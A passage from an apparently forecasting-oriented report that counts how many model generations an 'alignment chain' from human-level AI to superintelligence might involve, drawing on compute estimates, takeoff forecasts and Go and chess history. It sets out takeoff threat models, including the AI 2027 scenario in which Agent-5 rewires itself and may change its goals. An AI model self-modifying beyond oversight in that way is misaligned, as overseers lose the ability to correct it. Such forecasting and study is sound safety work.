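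The unreleased models also show why public version numbers are a poor record of an alignment chain. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it already had a model from September that scored 2.4 points higher. Anthropic's internal sequence from August to November went from Fable 5.1 through the three unreleased models, with gains of 1.2, 6.0 and 4.5 points. Each of the three has a clearly lower loss than the one before, so Anthropic must have done more pretraining each time, though it is unclear from the losses whether it started again from scratch.

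Opus 5.5 is better described as part of the same generation as Fable 5.2 than as a step between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic put both models through later training in the same batch, along with the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The four differ mainly in the size and strength of their pretrained models.

### What training after pretraining adds

The clearest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models with the same loss. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 AECI points in eight months while their loss stayed at 0.279. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 added another 6.5 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 used a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher.

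Reinforcement learning on an old pretrained model can therefore add as much capability as a new pretraining run, and in OpenAI's case it added about twice as much. But these comparisons are not controlled experiments. The Sonnet models may differ in ways that loss doesn't capture, and GPT-4.5 would probably have scored much higher if it had received the long training in reasoning that o1 and o3 had.

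The two stages also depend on each other. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If that is right, neither stage accounts for a fixed share of a generation's gain. A company could make a big jump by applying known reinforcement learning methods to a much better pretrained model, and it would be hard to say which one caused it.

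An estimate by Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is still useful, because it covers many models from different companies. Open-weight models are ones whose parameters anyone can download, so Ivanov could measure their perplexity himself. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, which range in size from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation of the form

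ECI = a + b × (pretraining loss) + c × (release date)

where c is the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as progress overall (35% to 75%). The equation fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores.

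Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and the result hardly depended on which he used. This is some evidence against the worry about OpenAI's test set. He is unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models, and it might well not. The Claude Sonnet models' gains work out to about 16 points a year at a constant loss, more than twice his figure. But those gains come from the period when companies were first introducing large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, while all the models in Ivanov's sample already had it. AECI points are also not quite the same as ECI points.

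A halt in pretraining would slow the sequence of model generations without ending it. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, a company that stopped pretraining could still add about half as much capability each year.

### Why raw compute is a poor guide

The limit of 10^26 operations that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) credits this clarification to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

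If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a model trained with 10^26 used five times as much compute, or 0.7 OOMs more. By the old rule of two OOMs per generation, these Claude models are less than half a generation beyond GPT-4. Yet some of them advanced the frontier, which by June 2026 was about 36 ECI points above GPT-4.

Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 operations. Those are the most capable models, so Anthropic's biggest jumps in capability may have needed more compute. The figure also may not apply to other companies, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

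Compute still matters, because companies use it for experiments, for generating training data and for running the models that help with research. The operation count of the final training run includes none of this. But an outsider who knew only that count for two successive models could infer little about the difference in capability between them.

### Yearly rates

Progress per year is easier to estimate than progress per generation because it doesn't require defining a generation. Genewein and colleagues give a conservative figure of about 1 order of magnitude a year for growth in effective compute, and Greenblatt uses about 1.2.

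According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In another Epoch AI analysis, the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Ivanov cites a more recent Epoch AI figure of 16.6. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used about 15, which is a fair summary of the other figures for recent progress.

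These rates obscure a difference between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of the blogger's comments that continues into late 2026, separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and whichever was ahead set the trend for the frontier.

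The AECI figures fit this account. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic's models gained 38.9 points, or about 23 a year. OpenAI's gained about 17 a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in their public one. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up both companies. Others attribute Anthropic's faster progress to AI help with its research, which would have very different implications for future progress.

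None of the sources converts effective compute into ECI points, but dividing the yearly rates gives a rough figure. If a year of progress adds 15 ECI points and 1 to 1.2 OOMs of effective compute, one OOM is worth 12.5 to 15 points. This assumes that the two continue to rise together, which they may not. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss improved 4 to 10 times as fast after early 2026 but that ECI did not accelerate nearly as much, so a conversion between loss and ECI from 2025 would have failed within a year.

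### Smaller steps, more often

GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 nearly three years after GPT-3. By 2026, named versions were arriving several times a year. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about eleven months, with at least GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 in between.

Each release was correspondingly smaller. The two steps in the Fable series added 4.7 and 4.8 AECI points. If an AECI point is about equal to an ECI point, each step was 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs by the conversion above. The step from Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's best unreleased model is 6.9 points, or about 0.5 OOMs. A named version in late 2026 therefore adds roughly 0.4 OOMs, a fifth of what a whole version number once added.

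The step looks even smaller when estimated from elapsed time. If effective compute grows by 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year, two and a half months add only 0.2 to 0.25 OOMs. This is lower than the 0.4 OOMs estimated from capability because Anthropic's models have recently gained about 23 points a year, not 15. At 12.5 to 15 points per OOM, that would correspond to effective compute growing by about 1.5 to 1.8 OOMs a year. Either Anthropic's effective compute has been growing faster than the general estimates assume, or each OOM has been adding more points. The 0.4 figure seems better to use because it starts from a measured difference in capability.

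Steps this small are close to the limit of what the tests can detect. The first reasoning models to take the lead on ECI were o1-mini at 136.6, o1 at 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and o3 at 147.1. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps the intervals for both o1 and o3. Counting every new record as a generation would therefore include some differences that may not be real.

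### The step counts

Superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines it, is about 2.5 to 10 OOMs above the best humans by the previous section's estimates, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 8. The table divides those distances by three possible step sizes: 0.4 OOMs for a named version in 2026, 1 OOM for roughly a year of recent progress, and 2 OOMs for a whole version number under the old rule. The division is this report's own calculation, using distances and step sizes from different sources.

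| Distance | Steps of 0.4 OOMs | Steps of 1 OOM | Steps of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 OOMs | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 OOMs | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 OOMs | 25 | 10 | 5 |

The counts run from about 1 to 25, a twentyfold range. (The lowest is slightly more than 1, which in practice means 2 because developers train whole models.) The distance from human-level AI to superintelligence contributes a factor of 4 to this range, and the capability added per generation contributes a factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the spread comes from how a generation is defined.

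That part of the spread comes from how people define a generation, not from uncertainty about AI. Two people who agreed completely about the distance to superintelligence and the speed of progress could still predict 5 and 25 generations, if one counted hundredfold jumps and the other counted named versions. Under a single definition, estimates would still range from 6 to 25 named versions, or from 1 to 5 hundredfold jumps.

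Of the three columns, the one for named versions comes closest to fitting an alignment chain, because what matters is how often a newly trained model replaces the previous one at the frontier. Even that column may be too low. If a version adds only the 0.2 OOMs estimated from the calendar, the range becomes about 13 to 50 versions. On the other hand, these are the steps that companies took in 2026, and they could take steps of a different size once they have human-level AI.

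The gain in skill per OOM is also uncertain. The estimate that superintelligence is 10 OOMs away is based on each OOM adding 1 standard deviation (SD), so a new named version, a step of 0.4 OOMs, would be 0.4 SDs better than the last. The estimate of 2.5 OOMs is based on 4 SDs per OOM, so the same step would add 1.6 SDs. At that rate, a generation with a hundredfold jump would add 8 SDs, and a model at the level of the best human would have to help align a successor that is most of the way to superintelligence.

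## How many steps do the main takeoff forecasts imply?

A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI would go from automating AI research to superintelligence. None of the main forecasts counts model generations, but most give an amount of progress or enough detail to estimate it. The step counts below are this report's own calculations, as are the conversions into OOMs unless a source is named.

### A decade of algorithmic progress in a year

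The simplest forecast comes from *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put ordinary algorithmic progress at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 5 a decade. He argued that automated researchers could probably make a decade's worth of progress in less than a year.

When Aschenbrenner wrote his forecast, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. He expected that it could soon run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and before long run them at 100 times human speed. He assumed that this increase in research effort, at least a millionfold, would make progress only ten times as fast, mainly because the automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than people have. To get ten times as much out of the same chips, they could run smaller experiments,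 predict more of the results in advance and catch bugs before starting. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.

The tenfold speed-up is still a judgement, and Aschenbrenner reports a good objection to it from James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research. If extra effort speeds up progress so much, they should be contributing more to the leading companies than they do. The comparison isn't exact, since automated researchers, unlike academics, would know the company's private methods.

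Aschenbrenner compares 5 OOMs to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was two version numbers. He also writes that after human-level AI, developers will "turn the crank one more time—or two or three more times". The same 5 OOMs would take about 13 versions if each added 0.4 OOMs, the size of a named version in 2026.

### Does automated research speed up or slow down?

A tenfold speed-up might not last, because the easiest improvements come first. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen next in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates as AI improves AI software without needing more hardware, so their simulation holds computing power fixed. It begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

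Davidson and Houlden expect 900 times as much labour to make software progress only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. Most of their evidence points to a larger speed-up. Five researchers from AI companies gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10, or 28 when the interviewers asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gives 15, by multiplying 30^0.5 for thinking speed by 30^0.3 for extra copies. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be conservative, and they note that weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements by then.

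What happens after the initial speed-up depends on r, the returns to software research. When the total research effort so far doubles, software doubles r times. Better software also provides more research labour, since AI now does the research, but new improvements become harder to find. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The equation is

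next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles overnight. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, which means that doubling the researchers speeds up research by only 23%. They assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens this to about 11 days. The next doubling would take 13% less time than that if r were 3, and 15% more if r were 0.6.

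Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached it by starting from one measurement and adjusting it five times:

| Starting point or adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's measurement for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
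| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse over time | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement of r, and the adjustments after it are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends heavily on guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Their roughly 60% chance of acceleration comes from spreading probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1.

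When progress does accelerate, the acceleration is temporary, because the simulation steadily lowers r as software approaches its limits. With the median values, the acceleration ends when r falls below 1, after roughly 2 orders of magnitude of software progress, about a sixth of the way to those limits.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before fully automating it, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32%, but they also used more optimistic values of r in that variant.

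A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall rate, including gains from more chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of this, so three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress. They put recent growth in effective compute at about 1 OOM a year, so the more aggressive of their two outcomes, ten years of progress in one, would be 10 OOMs. Aschenbrenner also forecasts a decade of progress in a year, but he counts only algorithms, which makes it 5 OOMs and his forecast considerably less extreme.

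If each named version is a step of 0.4 OOMs, three years of progress is about 8 versions and ten years is 25. Reaching superintelligence could take a different number. If superintelligence is about 8 OOMs above the best humans, three OOMs in the first year would cover less than half the distance.

Other forecasters think Davidson's r is too low or too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate r at about 4. They argue that he relies too much on how much less compute new algorithms need to match old performance, because new algorithms can also do things that old ones never could. They write that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never be as good as the top chess programs, even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles r to allow for new capabilities, but they think this is not enough.

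By contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect r to be near or below 1 once experiments and data are included, or to fall below 1 soon after research is automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize Erdil and Barnett's view as saying that efficiency would improve less than tenfold before progress depended on more hardware again. That is under 1 OOM, or at most 3 named versions.

### The AI 2027 forecast

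Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast as research for the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long each later milestone would take:

| Milestone | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Speed-up of software research | Median date |
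|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The superhuman coder matches the best human coder in AI research, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher. Both work at 30 times human speed and run in large numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every cognitive task.

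The second column assumes that people do all the research, without more chips. The four-year figure also leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland turn these times into dates by simulating how AI speeds up the work, with the speed-up growing between milestones. In their simulation, the 95 years shrink to about two months.

The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns. Each doubling of the total research effort so far improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. Suppose people take ten years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and another five to match its best. That second step increases total effort by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap in ability is twice as large, so total effort must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If going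 from median to best had taken ten years instead of five, the next gap would take 60.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the final gap, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, is about 1.5 jumps, where one jump is the size of the previous gap. They count a bit less than one jump for comparing the AI with a whole profession instead of one company, and about half a jump for extending its ability beyond AI research. They then round up because they expect r to change. Their 80% interval is 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. Because the required effort grows exponentially with the number of jumps, the time people would need without AI ranges up to a million years.

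The speed-ups also have little data behind them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's effect in three ways, which gave 417, 26 and 24. They set aside the 417 partly because it felt too high. For the next milestone, they used a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. Two gaps of that size multiply to about 10, which takes the speed-up from 25 to 250. The last factor of 8, from 250 to 2,000, is a rough guess. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

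The human-only times add up to 118 years, assuming a fixed workforce that finds each improvement harder than the last. That isn't equivalent to 118 years of ordinary AI progress, during which companies have kept adding researchers and chips.

Davidson and Houlden offer a better conversion. They treat the median researcher at an AI company as about the thousandth-best in the world, so twice the gap from median to best is a millionfold improvement in rank. They add a factor of 100 for the gap between the top human expert and their starting point, which they consider roughly equal to the superhuman coder. At Greenblatt's rate of 20-fold per OOM, the total of 100 million comes to about 6 OOMs. They guess that the final gap might add another 4. AI 2027's median forecast is then 10 OOMs in 13 months, which is among the fastest 20% of outcomes in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

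That guess of 4 OOMs looks low compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate of the last gap. At the same rate, a millionfold improvement in rank takes about 4.6 OOMs, and 1.5 times that is nearly 7. Using 7 instead of 4 would raise the distance from superhuman coder to superintelligence from 10 OOMs to about 13. At 0.4 OOMs per named version, that range is 25 to 33 versions.

The scenario has far fewer steps. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder of March 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human in September, and Agent-5 is the superintelligent AI researcher of November. These two replacements cover about 6 OOMs, or 3 OOMs each, which is more than seven times the size of a named step in 2026. Agent-5 covers the remaining 4 to 7 OOMs without a new name, and by mid-2028 it has finished rewiring itself and is far beyond the best humans in every field.

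For an alignment chain, that rewiring should count as at least one more generation, because it could change Agent-5's goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say in a note that they omit incremental models for brevity and expect more frequent releases than they describe, so the three named models are a minimum. Agent-2 is already in almost continuous training, with new weights every day.

In an alternative ending, the company stops using Agent-4 and rebuilds from an older model. This ending also takes two replacements, but the count starts from Safer-2, which can already do the work of the best researchers. Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4 in January 2028, Safer-3 is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task in February, and Safer-4 is superintelligent in April.

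### Errors in the timelines and a new model

The best-known criticism of AI 2027 concerns its forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive, which is the starting point for its takeoff forecast. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. titotal argued that there was little evidence for this shape and that it largely determined the result, almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start.

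The authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but they kept the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project still defends it by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length, so the trend must go to infinity at some point. This is a reason to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but it doesn't show when or how strongly.

The group found further problems while building a replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025. The old model included an assumption its authors hadn't noticed, that software improvements don't get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the old one. About two of those years came from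 giving early automation a smaller effect.

The AI Futures Model simulates three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding at the leading company. In the second, it becomes a SAR by matching the best human researcher at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. The simulation includes growth in computing power, which Davidson and Houlden and the old takeoff model left out.

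The third stage raises a question similar to the one about r. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median run of the new model, better research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. Doublings still get faster in 38% of runs, and 17% of runs are at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo likewise says he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when automation will arrive. The forecasts therefore still depend heavily on judgement, although the new model makes it easier to see where.

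### METR's estimate and the 2026 updates

The first of two updates in 2026 changed the forecasts little. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. For a simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up is currently 2, that it will be 20 when AI fully automates coding, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every 5 months. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding in May 2028.

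After weighing all the evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for automated coding, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland gave January 2030. They also judged that real progress had been 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. They revised the model to include the time needed to train new systems, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Less than three months later, the forecasts became much shorter. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on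 a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this put AI-driven acceleration 5 months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support these dates. Projecting the recent growth in research taste gives a SAR by the end of 2027, even if automation causes no further acceleration. Projecting AI company staff's estimates of how much AI increases their productivity gives mid-2028, although staff may overestimate the increase.

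METR's report had the largest influence on the new forecasts, but it is a narrow basis for such a large change. If Anthropic's progress were 1.3 times its old rate, the same calculation would attribute only a 1.2-times speed-up to AI. METR's estimate also covers only one company, and nostalgebraist suspects that company's acceleration came from reinforcement learning.

The forecasters also filtered the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in these runs is February 2027. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. The remaining runs are therefore unusual ones, from a model whose forecast had just proved seriously wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. The simple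 extrapolations seem to be better evidence for a SAR in 2027 or 2028 than the filtered model is.

Neither the AI Futures Model nor its updates give a number of generations. They predict when AI will reach certain levels of ability, but one model might pass through several levels during training, or several models might be needed to reach one, so the dates allow only a rough count. At the 2026 pace of one new Fable version every two and a half months, a one-year takeoff would include about 5 named versions and a three-year takeoff about 14. If those versions had to cover 8 OOMs, each would add about 1.6 OOMs in a one-year takeoff and about 0.6 in a three-year takeoff, compared with 0.4 now. A faster takeoff would have to cover the same distance to superintelligence with either larger steps or more frequent ones.

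### The forecasts compared

The table gives the number of steps at each of the three step sizes, rounded up to whole models. The figures for Aschenbrenner and for Davidson and Houlden cover one year of automated research, while those for AI 2027 cover the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both describe only a few large steps, but the progress they forecast would take many more steps of the size that companies took in 2026.

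| Forecast | Expected progress | Steps of 0.4 OOMs | Steps of 1 OOM | Steps of 2 OOMs | Steps the authors describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | at least 5 OOMs in a year | 13 | 5 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 60% likely | at least 3 OOMs in a year | 8 | 3 | 2 | none given |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 20% likely | at least 10 OOMs in a year | 25 | 10 | 5 | none given |
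| AI 2027 | 10 to 13 OOMs in 13 months | 25 to 33 | 10 to 13 | 5 to 7 | 2 replacements, then continued change within Agent-5 |
| AI Futures Model and updates | dates only | about 5 in a one-year takeoff or 14 in a three-year one, at the 2026 release pace | – | – | none given |

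## How quickly did AI go from human level to far beyond it in single fields?

AI passed the best humans in a few narrow fields years ago, so we can count the versions it took to get from champion level to far above it. It took one or two in the board game Go, while chess programs have improved in small steps for decades. AI matched professionals at forecasting world events only in 2026, and nobody yet knows how fast it will pull ahead of them.

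### Go

DeepMind built four main versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated all four on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength that chess players also use. Only differences between Elo ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win this share of their games:

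1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about a 76% chance of winning, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%.

| Version | Date | Result against people | Elo | Chance of beating the version before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 3,739 | 97% |
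| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | – | 5,185 | 87% |

The values in the last column are calculated from the ratings with the formula. The value for the last two versions fits the result of their match, in which Zero won 89 of 100 games.

The blog post *truth from zero* (December 2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players, which implies that they were rated just under 3,700. AlphaGo Lee was about as strong as the best humans. Master, which appeared ten months after AlphaGo Lee, was nearly 1,200 points stronger than the best humans, so the best human could expect to win about one game in 850 against it. Zero was only 327 points stronger than Master.

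People played too few games to confirm a lead this large. Master's sixty straight wins show, with 95% confidence, only that it would win at least 95% of such games, a lead of about 500 points. The rest of the estimate comes from games between programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

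Much of the jump from Lee to Master came from a better neural network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games to compare designs. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging two separate networks into a single network added about 600 more. Together, the two gains roughly equal the gap between Lee and Master.

Training compute also rose sharply. By outside estimates, training Master took about 22 times as much compute as any earlier AI system, and training Zero took about twice as much as Master. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as Zero, which puts Zero at about 2 × 10^23 operations. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two, which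 is as large as the estimated difference between Master and Zero.

Zero's strength also depends on search, which means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Without search, the same network scored 3,055, below even AlphaGo Fan and about 600 points below the best human. Adding search doesn't require a new generation of model, and neither does letting a language model reason for longer.

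Each training run contained a much longer chain of models than the four named versions. After every 1,000 training steps, a new copy of Zero's network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. The winner then played the games that its successors learned from. Zero's final run lasted 40 days and 3.1 million steps, so there were about 3,100 candidates. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, and about 43 replacements of that size would cover the gap between the best human and Zero. The training run resembles an alignment chain, except that the rules of Go determine which model is better.

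Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that AlphaGo Zero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations (SDs) of skill per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. He bases this on the learning curve of a shorter, three-day run. Between hours 15 and 40, Zero improved from about 2400 Elo, which he takes to be the level of the world's 1,000th-best player, to about 4000, somewhat above the best player. Assuming a field of 100,000 to a million players, that is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the compute, or close to 4 SDs per OOM.

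He has reasons to distrust this figure. Go programs took longer to cross the human range than it implies. The final version of Zero had a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, improved considerably more slowly, and that the rate without search might be closer to 1 SD per OOM.

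He also worries about the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Developers usually cut it partway through a run, and this can make progress look misleadingly fast. It probably matters little here, because the first cut seems to have come just after the period Greenblatt looked at. In the schedule Silver and colleagues published, it came after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps, or at about hour 41 if the steps were evenly spaced.

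### Chess

Computers passed the best humans much more gradually in chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, puts a beginner at about 800 Elo, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. AI Impacts estimates that the first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800, though it considers its sources unreliable. By 1984 the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had reached 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, so it was slightly better than an average player.

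In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. As AI Impacts notes, this doesn't show that Deep Blue should have been rated higher than him, since the weaker player can win a short match. The top machine rating passed the top human rating only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3558, 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's human record.

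These ratings rose by about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Progress slowed slightly once programs had passed the best human. If each year's best engine counts as a version, the average step after 2006 was 47 points, enough to score 57% against the previous year's engine. The step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master was 24 times as large.

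Draws explain part of the difference. In 2017 AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the champion program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as *truth from zero* reports. That score, 64%, corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points. Strong chess players can often draw against a better opponent, so a big improvement in play may add few rating points.

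Hardware probably explains some of the rest. The Swedish list ranks programs that run on ordinary personal computers, which get faster year by year. DeepMind, by contrast, could increase its computing power more than twentyfold from one version to the next. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of chess engines' progress to compute and the remainder to better algorithms.

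AI Impacts has also estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level in Go. Grace dates the end of that period to 2017, when Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took 3 years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising objects in photographs. All these estimates are from October 2020, so they leave out nearly everything that language models have done.

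The time AI spent within the human range was a poor predictor of how fast it improved afterward. Chess and Go programs both spent several decades in that range, but Go programs then gained more than 1,000 rating points in under a year, while chess programs took 14 years to gain fewer than 700.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run tournaments since 2024 in which AI bots estimate the probabilities of real events, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one and compares it with the professionals' combined forecast.

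On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability they gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability, for instance 57% where the professionals gave 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for every season in which both teams took part. The last column gives the model behind a leading bot that Metaculus built itself:

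| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | GPT-4o |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | o1-preview |
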